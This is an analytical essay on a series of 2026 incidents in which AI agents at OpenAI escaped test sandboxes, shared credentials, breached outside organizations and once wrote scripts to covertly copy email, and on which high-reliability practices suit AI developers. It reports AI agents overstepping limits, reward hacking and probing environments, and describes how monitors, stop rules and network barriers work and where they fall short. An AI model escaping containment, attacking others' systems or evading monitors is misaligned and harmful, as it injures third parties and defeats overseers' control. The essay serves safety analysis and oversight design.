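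Somebody at OpenAI had already seen agents exchange notes and reach the internet in May, however, so from then on the behavior was unexpected only to people who had not heard about it. The July attack was new in scale, but its main elements had appeared before, so novelty is a much weaker excuse for it than for the behavior's first appearance.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent agents, and messages from other agents. This resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents. But several parts of the combination had already appeared together in the earlier incidents. California's figure of 80 cases does not show how rare they were. If OpenAI ran many millions of tests, 80 would be a tiny share, but it would still mean several incidents a month.

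### Causes that belong to both groups

OpenAI has known for a decade that models find unintended ways to earn a reward, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had been a recent reminder. But OpenAI did not know how far this had gone. Its later review found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI could have measured the extent of this behavior at the time.

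The problem of impossible tasks was also only partly foreseeable. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could not have deleted every bad task, because it is sometimes difficult to tell whether a task can be solved. But it could have given agents an acceptable way to stop, or limited how long they kept trying. Hardly anyone, though, would have guessed that a flawed test task could lead to an attack on another company.

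The agents also used previously unknown software flaws. Security engineers assume that any large program contains such flaws, so they avoid relying on a single barrier. It was less certain how quickly the models could find and combine them. ExploitGym was meant to measure that ability, so the safety of the test should not have depended on the models lacking it. Rickover's engineers, by comparison, ran a reactor on land when they did not know how it would behave.

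OpenAI can fairly reply that the production safeguards would have distorted the measurement. In its later experiments, the propensity to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. But some of those instructions only tell the model to stay within bounds, and a tester could probably keep them while removing the filters that block hacking. OpenAI would still have had to check whether those instructions lowered the scores.

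Rapid change may also cause ordinary lapses. According to OpenAI's report, gaps often open when several unrelated changes to a system combine over days or weeks. An organization that keeps rebuilding its test environments therefore has more chances to misconfigure them, and fewer staff who know what a normal alarm looks like. Unstable technology may therefore have contributed to the incidents even where the immediate cause was a familiar mistake, though the published accounts do not show how much.

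The evidence is also uneven. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI tools to analyze them, and those tools were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier training incidents, the company's own investigation, and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. Outsiders have therefore examined the surprising behavior more closely than the missed warnings, for which the main source is OpenAI. METR has since called for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among the open questions whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the planned remedies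 would address it.

The public reports on the Australian portal do not establish whether an unusual model, a badly configured test or a weakness in the portal mattered most. People can also blame AI too readily. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, a cabinet secretary passed on speculation that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

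### What the developers stopped

After July, OpenAI shut down the research model and the models derived from it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and attacked its research environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned run did not restart until 28 August.

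A second pause followed on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. In a third kind of stop, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

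Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Stopped work | What prompted it | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber tests, early July | Agents took over the package service | About two days | Hugging Face breach |
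| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Another model reached the internet on 20 September |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | The 20 September escape | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic's external cyber tests and riskier training | Breaches of three organizations | Several weeks for the training | Outside staff from METR gained access to its systems |

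### A working authority to stop

OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its competitors did not have to wait. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done something less disruptive. The pauses were short and came after failures, but they still count against the claim in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that AI companies call for a slower pace and never seem to follow through.

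OpenAI also responded faster the second time. Almost eight weeks passed between the first known internet access through the package service in May and the alarm that finally led to a full response. In September, the pause seems to have begun on the day of the escape. Since August, the company has expected responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

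Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. A grid controller can similarly halt an operation by declaring "unstudied conditions". The rule is a recognizable high-reliability practice, and staff can follow it without understanding why the model is misbehaving. The half hour may still be too long, since agents can do a great deal in that time. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdowns for cases where nobody responds.

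The shelved release may be the most encouraging case, because the failure occurred in a test and customers never received the model. It also shows that senior managers were willing to give up a planned product. But they made the decision days after the September escape, while regulators and journalists were watching, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without that pressure.

A right to stop work also depends on staff being willing to use it. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had coordinated with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The three dispute this and fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement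 about safety. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that the remaining employees cannot easily tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, some employees may now hesitate to report a problem, whereas sailors on a carrier deck have a duty to speak up.

### Learning by trial and error

The order of events in the table is less favorable to OpenAI, because twice another escape followed after it had stopped, repaired what it had found and restarted. In September, a configuration error let a model out just after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments. Rochlin listed avoiding trial and error on the main task as one mark of an HRO, and by that standard OpenAI was not behaving like one.

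Trial and error is acceptable when errors are small and recoverable, as when a carrier crew practices parking aircraft. The Hugging Face breach was recoverable, although Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, citing California's complaint, reports that the company's security team spent two weeks dealing with it. But the company had not agreed to take part in the test, while early jet crews at least knew that they were flying dangerous aircraft.

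The next error may also be much larger than the last, because the harm an escaped agent can do grows with its abilities. A naval aviator's next crash, by contrast, would do about as much damage as the previous one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei heads a competing company and was arguing for a slower pace, but the general point doesn't depend on his forecast being right.

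OpenAI's best reply is that it now looks for errors before they hurt anyone. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigurations that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed these and told the software's maintainers. It says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is still trial and error, but the errors are deliberate and watched, as when Rickover tested components until they broke. The results imply that the environments OpenAI had been using until 20 September were still insecure.

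### After the October restart

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, and explained the restart publicly on 23 October. It had barred internet access for frontier-model training, tightened its network controls, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, METR and Redwood had announced a day earlier that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. These findings are a good reason to continue outside inspections.

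Outside inspectors do not yet have free access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI withheld some of the findings METR wanted to publish. The same article describes Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access", with limits on sharing information about subjects such as model designs. A later OpenAI program covers METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. Inc. Russia says that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Companies have legitimate secrets, but inspectors who can look only where a company agrees will have trouble finding lapses the company has overlooked.

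Misbehavior has also continued in a new form. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. The company suspects the behavior came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, but says it is not sure.

No familiar lapse obviously explains the email scripts. The agent could write them without anyone leaving a network open or ignoring an alarm, and if OpenAI's guess is right, a safety measure produced the hazard. Good isolation could have kept the scripts from doing harm even if they had run, but it would not have helped OpenAI predict that such training might lead a model to write them.

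## Which high-reliability practices need stable technology

A developer can isolate an agent without understanding it, but it can hardly write a procedure in advance for behavior nobody expected, such as the email scripts. Some high-reliability practices therefore depend more on familiar technology than others do, but most of the debate has been about whether AI developers should adopt the whole set.

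### Arguments against borrowing the practices

One objection is that airlines and hospitals can write good checklists because pilots and surgeons mostly know which steps matter, while a researcher trying a new training method mostly does not. If a developer copies the checklists anyway, its staff soon notice that the steps catch nothing. They tick the boxes without looking, then skip some. Because nothing bad happens, the main thing they learn from the checklists is to ignore safety rules.

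Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue strongly for learning from older industries, but they share this worry. They call it an open question whether the documents developers publish about their models and data reduce risk, and warn that a large amount of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none. This danger is a reason to avoid practices that do not suit AI developers, but checking that a test environment has no route to the internet suits them very well.

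Hospitals have tried to borrow these practices for longer than anyone else, with mixed results. *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013) found no hospital that had achieved consistent excellence throughout. One hospital group in Iowa reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years, although its own staff decided which events counted. *Design of high reliability organizations in health care* (Carroll and Rudolph, 2006) describes a gradual path from local autonomy to formal controls, and only then to open inquiry. At Anthropic's recent pace, nine years would cover more than a hundred models, so habits that take that long to establish should not depend on any one model.

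### Flying aircraft and designing them

Another objection is that people at the Berkeley sites repeated the same tasks and quickly learned whether they had done them well. A deck crew knows within seconds whether an aircraft has landed safely, while a research team may not learn for months whether a change in training made a model less trustworthy, and by then it is working on something else. On this view, AI research is more like designing a new aircraft than flying one, and the Berkeley researchers studied only operations such as flying. Schulman makes a similar distinction when he excludes research and development organizations from HROs.

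A frontier developer does both operations and research. Keeping a chat service running for a billion people is repetitive, gives fast feedback, and resembles operating a power grid. Training and testing new models is research, and the breaches of 2026 happened during that work. Failure in research is normally acceptable because it hurts nobody outside the laboratory. Once a failed experiment can lead to a breach at another company, the developer has to run it as carefully as an operator would, but without an operator's experience. Test flying is probably the best comparison, since the crew expects surprises and moves to harder conditions gradually.

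Aircraft design also shows how a good record can mislead. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the system worked differently in the new aircraft and Boeing did not tell pilots about the key differences. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that Boeing expanded the software's authority during development and let it rely on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed. Experience with the tanker applied much less to the new aircraft than Boeing had claimed, even though engineers understood nearly everything else about the 737.

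Aircraft designers also have a mature theory of flight, years to spend on each design and an outside body that must certify the result. Frontier developers have much less of all this, so comparing them with aircraft designers is no more reassuring than comparing them with flight deck crews, though it is fairer.

### Arguments for borrowing them

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made an early case for transfer in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argues that people and AI systems doing high-risk work together must function as an HRO, and that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. His example is police face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales, which correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Careful staff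 could check every alarm before anyone acted on it, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not. The technology would be equally stable in both settings, but the officer would have less time to catch its errors.

Kroll and colleagues answer the stability condition more directly. Large internet services are complex and change constantly, yet many are very reliable. The companies achieve this through site reliability engineering, whose main tool is the error budget, the amount of failure that managers decide in advance to accept. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, for example, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can hold back new features. Senior managers can often overrule them, but the company deliberately discourages this and requires a written review afterwards.

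This is good evidence that organizations can be reliable while their software changes. But an outage is obvious within minutes, engineers can often go back to the previous version, and a short interruption rarely does lasting harm. A hidden change in a model's behavior may take longer to notice, be harder to undo, and do lasting harm. Constantly updated software can also fail badly, as in 2024, when a badly formatted update to a security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

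Some standards clearly do not transfer. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has no counterpart in AI. Researchers have no historical failure rates or agreed list of the ways a system can fail, and systems change too quickly to be measured. Navaie would keep the underlying principle of demanding stronger evidence where a failure would be worse.

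Navaie also checked ten papers on making AI systems safe and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers that cite such a test could be as high as 28 percent. Independent testing does not need stable technology, but on frontier models it has to be quick, or the testers will report on a version no longer in use.

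### How well earlier disasters match AI developers

Barkett and colleagues compare frontier developers with NASA before the Challenger accident, the Three Mile Island plant and Boeing. They find four conditions behind the disasters: pressure to produce, confidence based on past success, a division of labor that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside oversight that loses its independence. They argue that all four exist at frontier developers today.

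OpenAI's experience best matches the problem with warnings, but it differs from the process Vaughan described. NASA's engineers reviewed a known danger and accepted it, while the people leading OpenAI's July response had not heard about the agents' notes. Only their decision to restart the tests resembled NASA's mistake.

Pressure to produce is plausible too, although OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release show that developers do not always give in to it. The claim that oversight eroded fits less well. Barkett and colleagues call AI governance "embryonic", and oversight that was never strong can hardly have eroded. Outsiders such as METR also gained more access during 2026. Developers do resemble Boeing in doing much of the safety assessment of their own products.

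The comparison has the reverse of the Berkeley study's weakness, since every organization in it had a disaster. Others may have worked under the same pressures without one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often such conditions end in failure, and that the evidence about AI developers would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose checking whether developers revise their safety policies after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

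Stable technology does not seem to offer much protection. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 before the 737 MAX crashes. The proposed remedies do not depend on stability either. A developer can take safety staff out of the release team's chain of command, or require a written answer to every safety objection, even if its models are new.

### Procedures and simulators

The seven practices below lose different amounts when technology changes.

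| Practice | What stable technology adds | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed procedures | Known causes and effects | Procedures for networks, permissions and alarms |
| Simulator training | A simulator that matches the equipment | Practice in handling surprises |
| Incident reporting without blame | A clearer idea of what is abnormal | Nearly all of it |
| Attention to small failures | A sense of what is normal | Investigation of events chosen in advance |
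| Authority to stop work | Known limits and a safe state | Stopping when in doubt, if stopping is safe |
| Deference to expertise | Long practice with the same equipment | Partial knowledge, spread among many people |
| Redundancy | Time to find shared flaws | Protection from checks that work in different ways |

Procedures depend on known causes and effects, which developers understand well for much of the equipment around a model. Withdrawing a login's permissions has the same effect whichever model was using it. A written check of the network and OpenAI's 30-minute rule on pausing also work for any model. Procedures that rely on how a model will behave are much weaker. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, a more explicit instruction nearly eliminated Astra's attacks on outside targets, but the same words may not work on its successor.

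Navy pilots needed a simulator that matched their aircraft. AI developers can run the real model and need to simulate only its surroundings, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's coding tasks. This is an unusual advantage, but the model may detect the simulation.

Staff can rehearse their response without an accurate forecast. Kroll and colleagues describe "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately break parts of a live service to practice recovering it, and the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. OpenAI did something close to such a drill in September, when it had agents try to escape from its research environments. As the company describes it, though, the exercise tested the environments and monitors more than the people who answer alarms. An organization could also plant a few suspicious notes in a test system and check whether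 the news reaches the person in charge, the step that failed in the July response.

### Reporting and small failures

Reporting without blame hardly depends on stable technology. Someone who sees something odd needs only a safe way to describe it, and the Navy collected hundreds of anonymous reports from pilots while jets were still new. Reports are arguably more useful when the technology is new because there is less other experience to learn from. Some go out of date quickly, such as a warning that a model tends to overwrite files, which may be useless once the developer retires that model. Others last longer, such as a warning that many test environments share one login, which stays useful until somebody fixes the problem.

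Reporting problems depends on trust, which an organization can lose whatever technology it uses. OpenAI may have lost some by dismissing three safety researchers. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in American aviation. Developers keep detailed records of what their AI agents do, but these can't replace reports from staff because they don't include what a colleague noticed and decided not to mention.

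Attention to small failures depends more on stable technology. An aircraft carrier crew can hear a break in the routine, but staff working with a new model have to decide whether an odd output is a warning or just how the model behaves. Barkett and colleagues concede that the difference is often unclear in AI, whereas an engineer can inspect a rubber ring and measure its erosion. People who investigated every oddity would have no time for anything else, and the constant alarms would dull their attention.

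A developer can partly solve this problem by deciding in advance which events always need an explanation, such as any attempt by an agent to gain access that its task did not grant. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain the internet access in May, even if nobody knew much about what was normal. The number of cases can also be manageable. For example, a small team could read all 34 cases that OpenAI's monitors flagged when Astra replayed tasks from the company's staff. Staff also need the authority to hold up work until they know the cause of an event, since NASA found and measured the damaged rings but kept flying.

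### Stopping without understanding why

People can sometimes tell that work should stop without understanding what went wrong. In an OpenAI experiment published in 2019, a coding mistake reversed the reward, so the training favored the kind of text that human raters had scored lowest. The model learned to write sexually explicit text overnight while the researchers slept. The raters could see the text getting worse and would not have needed to know about the coding mistake to halt the run, but they had no way to halt it.

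Stable technology helps here by giving people known limits. Without them, people can treat doubt as the limit, as grid controllers do. Kroll and colleagues focus on whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, because otherwise the person who raises it has to win the argument again each time. An error budget is one such agreement, but it needs a different trigger for catastrophic failures, because a company cannot wait for a set number of those before it acts.

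The safe state is harder to do without. A developer can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, so a false alarm wastes time and money. Stopping customers' agents partway through a task is riskier. Authority to stop therefore works best inside the developer's own research environments, where it was missing in early July.

Dietterich would go further and let an AI system halt operations when it detects overconfidence or complacency in the human team. That would rely on the model's judgment of people, and staff could learn to trust that judgment only through long experience with the same model. It might still be worth trying where a needless halt does no harm.

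### When nobody is the expert

On a carrier, deference to expertise means that the person who knows the arresting gear best makes the decisions about it. If a model does something that no earlier model has done, no one may be an expert on it. Seniority is a poor substitute, since the Navy's most experienced propeller pilots often had the most trouble with jets.

Usually, though, several people each know part of the answer. At OpenAI in July, for example, the knowledge was split between the responders and colleagues in other teams. According to Dietterich, HROs send descriptions of anomalies throughout the organization, hoping that someone with the right knowledge will see them. This practice suits new technology because nobody has to know beforehand who the expert is. But it also means sharing sensitive information widely, which AI companies are reluctant to do.

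The people who are best at building a model may not be the best at imagining how it could cause harm. Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning "curmudgeons" to look for the worst case, and mention a study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable in this role. They also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere. A critic needs independence, access to information, and someone who is obliged to respond.

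Experts on frontier models are also rarely neutral. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate these systems largely by building them, so the knowledge is concentrated in the companies that want to release them. Outside testers with good access can reduce this problem, but they usually know less than the companies' staff.

When nobody knows enough, handing the decision to the person with the best guess could make the guess look like knowledge. It would be safer to treat the situation as an unstudied condition and stop until someone has studied it.

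### When the copies share a flaw

Redundancy works only if the backups do not all fail together. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of tasks wrong, and a developer runs five copies and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12 percent of the time. If each copy still gets 5 percent of tasks wrong, but a shared flaw makes every copy wrong on the same 1 percent of tasks, the majority is wrong about 1.06 percent of the time, nine times as often. Adding more copies cannot bring that rate below 1 percent.

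*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that splits work into small steps and has several model runs vote on each one. The paper presents this as high-reliability organizing and counts the vote as deference to expertise. But if the runs come from one model, the vote is more like asking the same expert several times. It can catch errors caused by randomness in how the model chooses words, but not errors caused by the parameters all the runs share. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) also applies high-reliability principles to groups of agents, and any such design depends on how differently its agents fail.

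Dietterich recommended combining diverse models, which should help more, but even separately written software tends to share weaknesses. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to the same specification. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Frontier developers train similar architectures on much of the same public text, so their models probably share some mistakes too.

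Copies of a model can also influence one another, as they did during the Hugging Face attack. But some agents refused to join in, so even closely related agents don't always act alike. An agent that checks another's work may therefore catch problems, but it is a weaker safeguard if the two can exchange messages.

Human checkers have a similar problem. In *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, Tamuz and Harrison (2006) found that double-checking medicines can make people less alert, because each feels less responsible for finding the mistake. Kroll and colleagues likewise warn that redundancy brings new risks of poor coordination.

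The most useful backups for a frontier model probably work in quite different ways. A network barrier that blocks all outside traffic does not share the model's blind spots, and neither does a person who reads a sample of its actions. But even different safeguards can depend on the same login or server. Engineers working with stable equipment have years to discover these shared dependencies, while a developer that keeps rebuilding its systems has to look for them again after every change.

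## Keeping part of a changing system fixed

A developer that constantly rebuilds its systems can still keep some parts fixed, and its staff can get to know those parts well. These parts could be the version people use, the uses the developer permits, the environment a model works in, or the conditions a model must meet before work on it continues.

| Method | Held fixed | Free to change | Who decides |
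|---|---|---|---|
| Change control | The version in use, or the tests a new one must pass | Whatever passes the tests | The manufacturer and a regulator, or the developer and its customer |
| Restricted use | Permitted users and tasks | The limits, as evidence grows | The developer's managers |
| Stable surroundings | Isolation, records, alarms and stop rules | The model | Security staff and responders |
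| Safety cases and pacing | The argument or the waiting time required before the next step | Models and evidence | Senior reviewers, and perhaps a government |

### Change control in medicine and aviation

Change control means rules on who may alter a system, what they must test first and how they can reverse the change. The strictest rule is to change nothing. A business comes close to this if it keeps using the same dated version of a model and leaves its own software unchanged. But it also keeps every flaw in that version, and the developer still decides when to retire it.

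The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers change medical software under a plan it has approved in advance. Manufacturers normally need to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software retrained several times a year. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their risks, and sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. A version that fits the description and passes the tests needs no new application. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI products in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

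For software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans, the plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds the bleeding in a fixed set of test scans. The task and the test stay the same while the parameters change. Because scores vary by chance, the plan may allow a small drop, which the maker should measure from the original version. If each version could be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by five points without any update failing the test. NASA's reviews of the O-rings slipped in a similar way, with each starting from a slightly lower standard.

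Engineers who certify ordinary aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it. They can't do this with a neural network, because no particular part of it corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an approach called learning assurance, which checks the data and the training process instead. The developer specifies the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data cover them, tests the trained model on separate data, and confirms that the installed version behaves like the tested one. The model does not continue to learn in flight. This approach is less settled than the FDA's. EASA issued its current concept paper in March 2024 and put its first detailed proposal out for comment in November 2025.

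Both schemes suit narrow products because someone can specify the task, the conditions and the correct answers. A plan for a general-purpose model would have to describe what the next round of post-training will do, which developers cannot reliably predict. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. The tests would also have to cover uses that customers have not invented yet.

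A hospital could still write such a plan for a narrow product built on a frontier model. The developer would have to keep the old model available while the hospital tested the next one, and Google gave customers only eight weeks for its shortest-lived recent model.

### Astra's restricted cyber abilities

OpenAI could not narrow GPT-6 Astra's abilities, so it limited who could use some of them. Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

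OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

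Most customers received a version that refuses such work. A small group of testers got access to the advanced abilities first, and members of Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems, were to follow. Managers decide when to widen access. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The company has since applied the same idea to every frontier model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers.

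This envelope is harder to enforce than the five miles between aircraft. A controller can measure a distance, but a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. OpenAI therefore also judges the account, and refuses more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If an attacker could make twenty independent attempts at Astra's refusal rate, at least one would succeed about 83 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has filters and monitors behind the refusals, so the true chance of a successful attack should be much lower.

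Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will also prevent some legitimate work on fixing weaknesses. The company warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops, and stopping partway is not always safe.

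Staged release provides evidence about ordinary mistakes before many people depend on the model. It provides much less evidence about misuse, because OpenAI picks the first testers partly for their trustworthiness. It also stops working if someone steals the parameters, or if another developer releases an equally capable model without the same limits. It does not protect against the model's own actions inside the company, where the breaches of 2026 began.

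### Surroundings that outlast a model

A network barrier, a record of what agents did and a rule for stopping them can stay in place when the model changes. OpenAI rebuilt much of this after the Hugging Face breach. Its frontier training now runs in sandboxes on virtual machines, inside a cluster with no live internet access. It also removed shared services that agents might exploit and designed the barriers so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet.

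OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the monitoring uses simple detectors to read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and reasoning, and page staff if they find a likely breach of a critical boundary. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to keep agents' records in storage where nobody can later edit them. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page calls a way to track and stop AI workloads.

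Staff can learn these systems over years, as Navy crews learned arresting gear. But a developer does not know how hard its next model will test the containment, whereas the Navy knew how much the next aircraft weighed. Astra's browser attack was a sandbox escape. The same barrier can become less adequate with each new model, and a clean record with weaker models is little evidence that it will contain a stronger one.

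Some fixed safeguards should stay effective longer than others as models improve. Cutting the cable to the internet works almost as well against a very capable model as against a weak one, unless people carry the model's output across the gap or leave another route open. A software barrier has flaws that a better model may find. Monitors that read written reasoning had already lost some of their value between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A stop rule stays useful only if people can act on it in time. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something. Responders then have another 30 minutes, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the flag before anyone has to pause it.

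OpenAI's main answer is to have its strongest models keep attacking the barriers. This is probably the best test available, because the attacking models are close to the actual threat. But the result applies only to the models that took part, and a model that fails to escape may not have used its full capabilities. The developer can keep the same testing procedure for years, but each result becomes outdated at about the time the model that produced it is replaced.

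### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and calls the debate about applying it to frontier AI "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

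Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It might argue that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that monitors would catch an escape in time, and that the training does not reward attempts to escape. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as network tests or trials in which staff plant misbehavior for the monitors to find. If engineers then add a new package service, a good safety case shows reviewers which evidence the change has invalidated. In this example, the network tests no longer count, but the other two arguments may still hold.

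On 28 September 2026, three days before it resumed training its most capable models, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

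卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that the guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent looking for holes in the case, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a problem found later undermines the case, such as a new software flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run. These rules would have been useful in early July, when OpenAI restarted its tests without knowing why the agents were sharing passwords.

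The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a list of known hazards can leave out the one that matters. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and count an attempted escape as an incident even if the barrier holds. The last suggestion seems clearly right, because blocked attempts are the near misses that the Navy could not count. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by staff or customers.

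The same post quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must continue and then tries to limit the number of incidents. In his view, the company should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. No developer could prove that the probability of interference is zero. But OpenAI moved some way towards his position when it barred live internet access in October, and it could have done so before July.

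Safety cases can fail in older industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise full of errors, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway. A frontier developer is less likely to assume that a long service record makes its technology safe, but one that releases a model every few weeks may well reuse the last safety case, changing little but the name.

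### What outside auditors could check

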